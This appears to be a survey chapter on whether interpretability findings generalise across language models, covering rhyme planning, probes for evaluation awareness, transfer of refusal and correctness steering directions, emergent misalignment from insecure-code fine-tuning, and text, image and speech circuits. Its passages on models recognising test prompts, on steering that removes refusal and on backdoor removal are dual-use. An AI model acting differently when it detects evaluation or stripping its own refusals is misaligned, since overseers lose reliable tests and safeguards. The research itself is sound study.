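In most models, the steering results may have a simpler explanation than planning. Steering at the last word may just change which word the model tries to rhyme with, and the model may look back at that word whenever it needs to. The regeneration test is better evidence that models prepare for the rhyme, but it does not show how far ahead they do so. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied a stricter definition of planning to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

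*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce the original experiment more closely in small open models. Steering had a similar pattern of effects, but no probe found the planned word at the line break. The paper notes that reproducing the pattern of effects does not establish that the models use the same circuit. The original report did not give the steering strengths, so the researchers had to work them out.

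### How the choice of models can create a trend

Some surveys look for trends across models. Researchers had found that a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended this to 15 models, by its own count, and reported that the signal grows steadily with model size. But it left Qwen models out of its main analysis because they did not follow the trend, and cited signs that their training data included test data.

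*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. It reported AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and rose to 0.75 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test data.

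These results rule out a general law, but a trend could still hold within the model families that the earlier survey tested. That survey used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

Manek also found that the probe's best layer moved from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones, and suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. The result for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose best layer was the first of 48, has a simpler explanation. Manek's probes read the residual stream as it enters a layer, so at the first layer no attention head or MLP block had yet changed it. The probe could respond only to which words the prompt contained, so its success is not evidence that the model recognises a test.

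The best layer varies for other properties too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared directions that separate true from false statements in 14 models from six families and found no fixed depth at which to look for them.

### How the original claims fared

| Original claim | First tested mainly on | Survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers makes answers more truthful | Llama 1 models | Da Silva and colleagues, 10 models | Clear gain in Llama 1, little or none in most others |
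| A few heads carry a task learned from examples | A handful of models, including GPT-J | Da Silva and colleagues, up to 36 models | Held for some models and tasks |
| One residual-stream vector can replace the examples | A handful of models, including GPT-J | Da Silva and colleagues, the same set without Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 | 35% of model-task pairs passed the 90% threshold |
| Induction heads drive in-context learning | Models with one to three layers | Yin and Steinhardt, 12 models | Other heads mattered more for learning from examples |
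| Massive activations are constants that the model needs | LLaMA-2-7B and 13B | Owen and colleagues, 18 models | Constant in all 17 models that had them, clearly needed in nine |
| Models plan rhymes and store the plan at the line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Maar and colleagues, 23 models | Signs of planning in all, strong effect at the line break in two sizes of Gemma |

Broad claims, such as that models prepare for a rhyme, held up better than claims about where or how they do it. Six claims are too few to estimate how often findings generalise, especially since researchers may prefer to retest claims they already doubt.

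### What surveys can miss

These surveys cover only models with public weights, the largest of which have about 70 billion parameters. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the original rhyme result in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Surveys also tend to count related models as separate cases. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models, but these are the base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 models, one of which has no public base version. If all 23 were independent, the 95% lower bound on the share of models with the effect would be 88%. With 12 independent cases, it would be 78%, and lower still if models from the same family tend to agree. Da Silva and colleagues count Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 as different families, and their 14 families come from only eight developers.

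Researchers who survey many models usually study each one less closely. Ma and Rui's main patching results, for example, come from five pairs of prompts per model. Surveys also tend to report averages, which can hide individual items where steering backfires. Studying one model more closely can change how a result is interpreted, as it did for the probe at the first layer of Qwen 2.5 14B.

Using the same settings for every model can make a method look worse than it is. Function vectors, for example, did much better after the search than with default settings. At least one model has a refusal direction that works only at an unusual depth, so steering every model at the same relative depth would make the method appear to fail on that model.

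Researchers can guard against this by tuning the method for each model on one set of items and testing it on another. They should also include the model from the original study. When Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on Llama 1 7B, they got the same MC1 score as the original study, 0.32, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to have caused the failures in other models.

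## Experiments that carry a finding from one model to another

A survey repeats the analysis in every model. Researchers can also build a tool, such as a refusal direction, in one model and use it in another. If it works about as well as a tool built in the second model, the two models represent something in a corresponding way, and researchers may not have to collect new labelled data for each model.

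Carrying a finding from one model to another first requires a map between the two models' activations, because these do not share coordinates and may differ in length. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned such maps and used them to transfer steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested the idea on many more models, including larger ones, and investigated why it sometimes fails.

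### Carrying a refusal direction

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Each model served both as a source, in which they built the tool, and as a target, in which they tried it out. That makes 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs. For refusal, the procedure was:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and record the residual stream at each prompt's last token, usually halfway through the layers.
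2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activation from the source's.
3. Compute the refusal direction in the source, as the average activation on 128 harmful requests minus the average on 128 harmless ones.
4. Pass this direction through the map and rescale it to a standard length.
5. Add it to the target's residual stream while the target answers 64 new harmless requests, and count the refusals.
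6. Repeat step 5 with the target's own refusal direction and with control directions of the same length.

A linear map is determined by what it does to each coordinate direction. Suppose the source model's activations have two numbers and the target model's have three, and the map turns (1, 0) into (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0, 1). A source direction of (3, 1) then becomes 3 × (0, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (1, 6, 1).

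The result is expressed as recovery, the effect of the carried tool as a share of the effect of the target's own:

recovery = (carried − none) / (own − none)

If the target model refuses 2% of harmless requests without steering, 62% when steered with its own direction and 32% when steered with the direction carried over from the other model, recovery is (32 − 2) / (62 − 2) = 50%.

The controls were fully random directions, random directions at right angles to the target's own direction, and random source directions passed through the map. The last kind tests whether the map turns almost any direction into one that causes refusal.

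### How recovery depends on the map

Armstrong and colleagues transferred two other tools between models in the same way. The first is a correctness direction. For each of 50 questions with known answers, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences. To answer a multiple-choice question, they pick the option that lies furthest along this direction. They tested it on science exam questions (ARC) and on TruthfulQA. The second tool is a probe that distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones.

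The main thing they varied was the set of prompts used to fit the map. The table gives recovery for refusal and correctness, and plain accuracy for sentiment, where the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
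| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool is used on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Control: random source direction, carried | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The scores for ARC can fall far below zero because "none" in the formula means picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This already works much better than guessing, which is the best a random direction can do.

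For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions brought average recovery to 102%. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this with five random draws of the prompts for each pair of models. Of the 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, and the worst recovered 44%. The correctness tools needed more extra prompts. On ARC, 10 extra questions gave about 43% recovery, and it took 200 to reach 88%.

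Once the map included such prompts, the refusal results did not depend on whether the two models came from the same family, and they depended little on model size. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and one from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model. On ARC, however, the two smallest models were unreliable sources, with recoveries from −25% to 89%. Every larger source recovered at least 86%.

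These figures for refusal come from one steering strength per target, the lowest of five at which the target's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless requests. Recovery is a ratio of two steering effects, so it could depend on the strength chosen. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, calculated another such ratio, between the effect of steering on models in ordinary chat and its effect on models working as agents. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Armstrong and colleagues checked whether this affected recovery for one random draw by comparing the effects over the whole range of strengths. Recovery was then 67% with ordinary questions and 95% with the added requests, so the gap was smaller but remained.

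### Why unseen directions shrink to nothing

Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty equal to a constant, λ, times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps weights small unless larger ones reduce the squared errors by more than they increase the penalty.

The effect is easiest to see with one number per activation. Suppose the target's activation is always *a* times the source's, and the regression has to estimate *a* with a weight *w*. Let *s* be the spread of the source's activations in the training data, meaning the sum of their squared distances from the average. The regression minimises

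s(a − w)² + λw²

and setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

w = a × s / (s + λ)

With λ = 1, a spread of 99 gives a weight 99% of the true value, a spread of 1 gives half, and a spread of 0 gives zero. In a real model, the same formula applies separately to each of the perpendicular directions along which the source's activations vary.

This explains why the map fitted on mathematics failed. Mathematics questions hardly vary along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so the map shrinks that direction almost to zero. Rescaling the result to the standard length does not help, because most of what is left points in other directions.

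The coverage score *c* measures how much of a tool survives the shrinkage:

c = length of the source direction after scaling by s / (s + λ) / length before

Suppose a refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the training data vary a lot along the first coordinate (factor 0.99) and not at all along the second (factor 0). The scaled direction is (0.792, 0), so *c* is 0.79. Researchers can calculate the score before they try the tool, without labels from the target.

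Armstrong and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the carried direction can point away from the target's own. If the two models' activations are linearly related on the prompts concerned, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is a number that depends on the pair of models and the tool, and is never below 1. In the best case, κ = 1, the bound works out as follows for refusal:

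| Prompts used to fit the map | Coverage | Largest possible angle if κ = 1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 0.46 | 63° | 2% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 28° | 54% |
| Plus similar prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 16° | 88% |
| Plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 0.97 | 14° | 102% |
| Plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests | 0.995 | 6° | 102% |

For example, at a coverage of 0.88, √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.475, which is the sine of about 28°.

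A direction that is 28° off still has 88% of its length pointing the right way, so a recovery of only 54% looks low. One reason may be that refusal is very sensitive to strength. Doubling the strength of the target's own direction from 0.2 to 0.4 raised average refusals from 27% to 66%, so a slightly weaker push can lose much of the effect. The other possible reason is that κ is larger than 1.

### What κ hides

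The true relation between two models stretches some directions more than others. κ is the largest stretch factor for any direction divided by the stretch factor for the tool. If the source's refusal direction keeps its length and the most stretched direction doubles in length, κ is 2. The bound then rises from 28° to 72° at a coverage of 0.88, and from 6° to 12° at 0.995. With κ = 3 and a coverage of 0.88, the formula gives a sine above 1, so it doesn't rule out any angle.

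κ is large when the target represents the property only faintly compared with other things. Researchers cannot calculate it exactly, since that would require knowing the true relation that the map is meant to estimate. A high coverage score therefore shows that the prompts are adequate, but it does not guarantee that a particular pair of models corresponds well.

The results fit this. Over more than 16,000 runs with different tools, maps and pairs, higher coverage went with higher recovery, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. But when Armstrong and colleagues kept the map's prompts fixed at the ordinary questions, coverage did not predict which pairs would have high recovery for refusal (a correlation of −0.05). Recovery then depended mostly on the target model, ranging from an average of 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. No single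 level of coverage is enough for every tool, either. With ordinary questions, coverage was similar for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA (0.64), but recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA.

A second check does compare pairs. It replaces the target's activations with the map's predictions on ordinary prompts and measures how much the target's next-token probabilities change. When Armstrong and colleagues chose the source with the smallest change for each target, recovery with ordinary questions rose from 54% to 67%.

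The proof also assumes that the relation is close to linear. This seems a reasonable approximation, since a nonlinear map predicted the target's activations only slightly better and recovered the same 54% of refusal steering. The missing prompts are therefore a better explanation of the loss than the use of a linear map.

### Other evidence for the coverage account

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had found that maps between models can break down when the subject changes (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026, *Thinking in Different Spaces*). This happens because the questions used to fit the map don't cover the new subject. The newer study measured the effect with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. Its ordinary questions came from nine areas, and a map fitted on one area had an R² of 0.48 on new questions from that area but −1.94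 on questions from the others. One map fitted on all nine areas reached 0.47. But a map fitted on eight areas scored −0.62 on the ninth, so variety alone did not let a map extrapolate.

Fitting the map on text about the same topic is also not enough. The map fitted on ordinary questions, including 600 from ARC, recovered only 16% of the benefit on ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but this map was fitted only on questions.

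*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) provides independent evidence by transferring language-steering vectors from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. For Bulgarian and English, steering was 31% accurate with the smaller model's own vector and 1% accurate with the transferred one. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. That would be expected if the map between the models must be trained on text in a language to transfer its steering vectors, but the models may also represent rare languages less similarly.

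Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on data from the task itself, so their successful transfers fit the account as well.

### What a high recovery shows about the two models

A recovery of 102% does not prove that two models refuse by the same mechanism, because a direction from a model that rarely refuses can also transfer well. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests, and its own direction made it refuse at most 20% of harmless ones, so Armstrong and colleagues left it out as a target but kept it as a source. When the map used 256 requests of each kind, every run recovered at least 67% of the target's own effect, including all those with Mistral as the source.

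A direction that hardly controls refusal in the source model can therefore control it well in the target. The map seems to transfer the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which Mistral also represents, and the target then responds to it by refusing. This is more direct evidence for a shared representation of harmfulness than for a shared refusal mechanism. Refusals for other reasons, such as missing information, may have different directions, which these experiments did not try to transfer.

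The added requests also give the map information about where the target represents harmful and harmless requests, and the difference between those locations is the target's own refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues found that 16 labeled requests of each kind are enough to compute a direction in the target that recovers 97%. Carrying a direction over from another model gives 103% in the same comparison, so it saves no work.

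Carrying over the other two tools reduces the amount of labelled data needed in the target model. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, a carried correctness direction recovered 88%. A direction built in the target from the same questions without labels recovered −14%, and matching the carried one took about 25 labelled questions. With 10 reviews, a carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews. These two tools are therefore the better case for reusing an interpretability result, even though their recoveries are slightly lower.

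### When random directions work just as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on insecure code. The fine-tuned models often put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction, the average difference in final-layer activations between the fine-tuned and original versions on 115 prompts. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers with code by 21 to 51 out of 115.

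Syed then carried the directions between models with ridge regression. In 6 of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction reduced the number of answers containing code by 13 to 46. But in all six, at least one kind of control direction had at least half that effect. In Llama, for example, the direction carried from Qwen lowered the number from 79 to 33, and all three kinds of control had at least half that effect. Syed concludes that carried directions change behaviour without targeting misalignment.

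Low coverage could explain part of this result. Syed fitted the maps on 115 prompts, whose activations can vary along at most 114 perpendicular directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. If the misalignment direction lay largely outside those 114, the carried version would be little better than random. This is a guess, because Syed did not measure coverage.

But coverage does not explain why random directions worked so well. When Syed tested Llama's own direction, random directions of the same length changed at most 2 of the 115 answers. Random directions as long as the one carried from Qwen changed at least 23. Both sets were in the same layer of the same model, so their length is the most likely reason for the difference. Syed's method uses a carried direction at whatever length the map gives it, and that length may have been enough for almost any direction to disrupt the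 answers. A carried direction might therefore still be specific at a lower strength. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every direction the same length.

The two studies also measured different things. Many kinds of disruption can stop a model from adding code to an answer, but few will make it politely decline a harmless request, so a random direction is less likely to produce the second effect. Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether directions carried over from another model could remove refusal. These reproduced most of the effect of the target model's own directions, while random directions had very little effect.

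### Small models, and information that models hardly use

Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) found that transferred steering vectors work for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues did not find this drop, since their two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering. Pinto notes that Agarwal measured success by win rate at a chosen strength, not recovery, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Agarwal's study also predates the coverage score, so it is still unclear whether low coverage caused the drop.

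*Convergence Without Understanding* trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, not much better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers then removed the part of the activations that the probes relied on, separately within each model. This changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions on the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5% on a larger set of 224 problems, each solved by at least ten of the models.

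Coverage is irrelevant to the removal test, because that test involved no transfer between models. The result does limit what can be concluded from the correctness tools. Armstrong and colleagues used those tools only to read activations, not to steer the models, so high recovery does not show that either model uses the information to choose an answer. The refusal direction provides stronger evidence of such use, because adding it changed the target model's behavior.

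Coverage explains the failures across subjects and languages well, and it may explain part of Syed's result. The remaining disagreement arises because the studies used different steering strengths and tested different behaviours, and some did not intervene.

### Dictionaries that several models share

A map can also connect a model to a dictionary of labelled features. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) started from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose features already had descriptions. They ran Gemma and another model on the same texts and fitted a map between the features and the other model's activations. A researcher could then pick the features for a topic such as "gardening" and steer the other model towards it without training a new autoencoder.

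A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B used two sets of steering vectors for the same ten concepts, one built in Llama itself and the other built in the Gemma dictionary and carried over to Llama. The vectors were scored by how much they increased the share of outputs that expressed the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own vectors scored 37.8% and the carried ones 32.2%, while random directions scored about 2.5%.

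The type of map made a large difference here. The successful one, orthogonal Procrustes, can only rotate or reflect the space. Ordinary linear regression without a ridge penalty averaged 4.6, hardly better than random directions. A transfer can therefore fail because of the fitting method, even when the models do correspond.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one dictionary on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each shared feature has one vector in Llama and another in Qwen. To transfer a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, they found the features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and took a weighted average of the matching Qwen vectors. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter users in much the same way as Llama. As Syed points out, the experiment had no random control directions, so it shows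 that the transfer can work but not how specific it is.

Tools with more parts may carry over less completely. *VERS* (2026) used a natural language autoencoder trained on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. A direction that shortens the model's reasoning and reduces expressions of doubt worked in Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters, after the researchers tuned its strength for each. However, activations rebuilt from the autoencoder's descriptions kept only 33% to 39% of the variation in two larger models, compared with 63% in the original. All the models came from one family and shared a tokenizer.

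### The finding has to exist in the target

Recovery is measured as a fraction of the effect of the target's own tool, so it has no useful meaning where that tool does not work. Armstrong and colleagues left out such cases. Their refusal results cover 10 of the 11 models, and their ARC results cover 9, because the correctness direction gave Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B little or no benefit. All 11 qualified on TruthfulQA. The 88% recovery on ARC therefore applies only to models in which the finding holds. Predicting whether it will hold in a new model also requires the share of models that qualified, and the ARC share, 9 out of 11, comes from a small sample of models from only five families.

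It can be hard to tell whether a finding exists in a model. Armstrong and colleagues had planned to steer every model halfway through its layers. Steering Qwen2.5-72B with its own refusal direction had no effect at a quarter or half of the depth, at any strength they tried, but at three quarters it made the model refuse every harmless request. Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse, refusing 100% of them at a quarter and half of the depth and at most 6% at three quarters. Researchers therefore need labelled requests to find the right depth in each target model.

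Some features may exist in only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of their dictionary for features found in only one of the two models. In Qwen, they found one that controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and in Llama, one for American exceptionalism. To check that such features were exclusive, they used a separate linear map to transfer them to the other model, and for many the effect did not carry over. But by the coverage argument, a map will also fail to transfer a feature if the text it was trained on rarely touches on the topic. A failed transfer is better evidence that the other model lacks the feature if the map was trained on plenty of relevant text.

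All of these methods need access to the activations of both models, so outsiders cannot use them on models they can only prompt. The methods have also mostly been tried on directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not transfer circuits, and a map between residual streams could not do so by itself. It translates the vectors that heads and MLP blocks read and write, but it does not show which heads in the target model read and write them.

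## The same task given as text and as an image

A vision-language model can count bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The same heads and MLP blocks process both, so a circuit found for the list might also explain how the model handles the picture. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by finding a circuit for each form of a task and comparing the two.

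### Five paired tasks

In each of the five tasks, the question stays nearly the same and only the material it refers to changes:

| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A picture of objects | How many trees are there? |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation, such as 10*48 | A picture of a printed calculation | What is the result? |
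| Spatial order | A sentence listing four coloured objects | A picture of four coloured objects | What colour is the third from the left? |
| Factual recall | A name, such as Dennis Rodman | A photograph of the person or landmark | What sport does this athlete play? |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture of a scene | Is the scene happy, sad or neutral? |

Nikankin and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, the model was more accurate on text than on images. For example, Qwen2-VL solved 99% of the typed calculations but 68% of those in pictures. Both exceptions were in Pixtral. In one of them, it counted objects correctly in 66% of pictures and 49% of lists.

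Nikankin and colleagues calculated attribution scores in much the same way as EAP-IG, and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. A component in these circuits is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position in the prompt, so the same head counts separately at each position. The image circuits were on average more than twice as large as the text circuits, which they attribute to the larger number of tokens in an image.

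### Data, query and answer positions

To compare the circuits, they divided each prompt into three parts:

- **Data positions** hold the list, name or description in the text version, and the visual tokens in the image version.
- **Query positions** hold the question.
- **The answer position** is the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer.

The text and image versions use almost the same words in the query and answer, so those positions correspond directly. No single word in the data matches a particular patch of the image, so for the data positions Nikankin and colleagues compared only which heads and neurons the circuits contained, regardless of position.

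Two large circuits will share some components by chance, so they corrected the overlap using random circuits of the same sizes:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

Suppose a model has 1,000 components at the answer position, and the text and image circuits each contain 200 of them. Two random sets of 200 would share about 40, an overlap of 40 / 360 = 0.11. If the real circuits share 100 components, their overlap is 100 / 300 = 0.33, and the corrected overlap is (0.33 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.25. A corrected overlap of 0 means the circuits share no more components than random sets would.

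The corrected overlap averaged 18%. It was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position. The models therefore used largely different components even when processing the same question.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between text and images. The correction does not adjust for differences in circuit size. If one circuit has 50 components and the other has 200, their overlap cannot exceed 0.25, even if the larger one contains the smaller one. Nikankin and colleagues also did not report how much two text circuits for the same task overlap when the search is repeated on different prompts, and resampling the prompts can by itself change a circuit considerably.

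### Swapping parts of the circuits

As with differently worded prompts, circuits with different components can still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested for such a functional match as follows:

1. Take the text circuit and replace its query part with the query part of the image circuit.
2. Run the model on the text version of the task with everything outside this hybrid circuit disabled, and measure faithfulness.
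3. Do the reverse with the image circuit on the image version, and average the two results.
4. Compare this average with the faithfulness of the original circuits, and with the result of swapping in the same number of random components.
5. Repeat the test for the data part and the answer part.

The swap moves no activations from one prompt to another. It only changes which components stay switched on.

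Swapping the query or answer part had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data part reduced it to the level of random components. The model therefore seems to treat the two versions of a task differently mainly when it processes the list or picture, before combining it with the question.

The failure of the data part is more convincing than the success of the other two, because the test was lenient. Each component that stays on keeps all its outgoing connections, as in the source-level test described earlier. Nikankin and colleagues also kept the borrowed data components active at every data position, because data positions do not correspond between the text and image versions. If anything, this should have helped those components, but they did no better than random ones.

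### What a text circuit says about images

Suppose a researcher has found the circuit that Qwen2-VL uses to count words in a list. These results suggest that the heads and neurons that process the question and produce the answer could also do those jobs when the model counts objects in a picture. But the model mostly uses different heads and neurons for pictures, so it might still be able to count objects in them with the text circuit disabled. The researcher could learn almost nothing about how the model reads a picture by studying the part of the circuit that reads the list.

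If a safety researcher found a circuit for recognising dangerous requests by testing only typed requests, its data part might likewise play no role when a user sends a photograph of the same request. The arithmetic task is the closest parallel because its images contain only printed characters, and even there the text and image data parts were not interchangeable.

### Feeding late image representations back into earlier layers

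Nikankin and colleagues then investigated why accuracy is lower on images. At each layer, they compared every visual token's activation with the activations of all the data tokens in the matching text, and kept the highest cosine similarity. The average of these values rose slowly through the layers. By the time the image representations resembled the text ones, the model had already moved much of the information to later positions in the prompt.

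If the resemblance comes too late to be useful, supplying it earlier should help. Back-patching does this in two runs:

1. Run the model on an image prompt and save the visual tokens' activations at a late layer, or at a few neighbouring ones.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but overwrite the visual tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

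For counting in Gemma 3, back-patching worked best when it copied activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Across all models and tasks, back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. It also raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images. Repeating back-patching within a run usually lowered accuracy.

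The gains were uneven. The largest, 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral, was about a quarter of the combined gains, and without it the average would be about 3.7 points. Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Nikankin and colleagues reported the result for the best layers in each case, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts.

The reason back-patching works is less certain. It gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might help whether or not they come to resemble text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text was already above 97% for sentiment in all three models and for arithmetic in two of them, so it had little room to rise.

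Cosine similarity is also a crude measure of shared meaning. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, compared how three models represent a label such as "angry" when given an angry voice and when given a written description of one. Less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity was explained by whether the audio and text had the same label. Nikankin and colleagues compared each image only with its own text, so some of the rise in similarity they measured could come from image and text representations becoming more similar in general, even for unmatched pairs.

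### The same comparison for speech

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, applied nearly the same method to two models that accept speech, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. A typical item states that someone has been married three times, either in writing or in synthetic speech, and asks how many times, with two answers to choose from. The table compares the corrected overlaps with those for images:

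| Position | Text and images, average of three models | Text and speech, Qwen2-Audio | Text and speech, Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | About 0.01 | Above 0.40 |
| Query | 0.12 | 0.54–0.68 across both models | 0.54–0.68 across both models |
| Answer | 0.38 | 0.66–0.89 across both models | 0.66–0.89 across both models |

The swap tests for speech agreed with those for images. Swapping the query or answer part preserved performance, while swapping the data part reduced it almost to the level of random components. The functional result is more credible now that it holds for two kinds of input and five models. However, the circuits for speech and text overlapped more than those for images and text, possibly because a recording contains the same words as the written sentence, or because every answer was a choice between A and B.

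In Ultravox, the data parts for speech and text shared many components but were not interchangeable, so the same heads and neurons apparently process the two differently.

Cho and colleagues used back-patching for a different purpose. They gave the models a recording and a text that contradicted each other, and measured how often the answer followed the recording. Back-patching raised this share from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The recording therefore had more influence on the answers, but this doesn't show that the models understood it better.

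In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the difference to the answer stage. They gave four models the same questions as speech and as text. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni got 73% right from text and 60% from speech. In this model and in MiniCPM-o, the speech and text representations became similar in the middle layers, but the late layers separated the right answer from the wrong ones to different degrees for the two formats. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations never became very similar.

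This may not contradict the swap tests, since the same components could produce the answer in both cases and do worse with speech because they receive poorer information. Hsu and colleagues also grouped the questions by which version the model had answered correctly, so a larger late margin for the successful version is partly expected. They acknowledge that this comparison shows where the two versions diverge but not why.

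Models can also recognise things in audio that a transcript leaves out, such as an emotion or an animal sound. Lin, Yang and colleagues compared the 100 or 200 neurons most specific to each of these labels in audio and in text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the two sets overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.13, but in all three models, matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones. A small overlap can therefore still be specific to the concept. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) found the same pattern between emotional voices and facial expressions.

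### Factual recall and counting from images

To answer a question about a person in a photograph, a model must recognise the person and then recall the fact. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 vision-language models on such questions, discarding every image whose subject the model could not name. Even so, 11 of the 14 recalled facts less accurately from an image than a text model did from the name. For most of the 14, this was the text model they were built from.

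When text models recall a fact, they rely mostly on the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Given an image instead of a name, three models from the LLaVA family used only the middle-to-late layers at the last token. They did not recognise the subject until the middle layers, too late for the early layers to retrieve the fact. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B recognised the subject early and used both sets of layers.

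Nikankin and colleagues found almost no shared components at the data positions in the same Gemma model. The apparent conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' result may come from what each group measured. Venhoff and colleagues measured whole attention and MLP layers, while Nikankin and colleagues measured single heads and neurons. The model may use different neurons in the same MLP block for a name and a photograph, so a claim about which layers matter can carry over to images even when a list of neurons does not.

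The two studies differ more on back-patching. Venhoff and colleagues tried it on questions that the LLaVA models had answered wrongly and their text models correctly. It fixed 13% of them, no better than inserting the text model's activations at random positions, which fixed 16%. Inserting them at carefully chosen positions fixed 35%. This supports the idea that the early layers lack something they need, but not that the model's own late layers can supply it. Nikankin and colleagues also saw their smallest gains on factual recall, so back-patching may suit tasks in which the answer is visible in the image.

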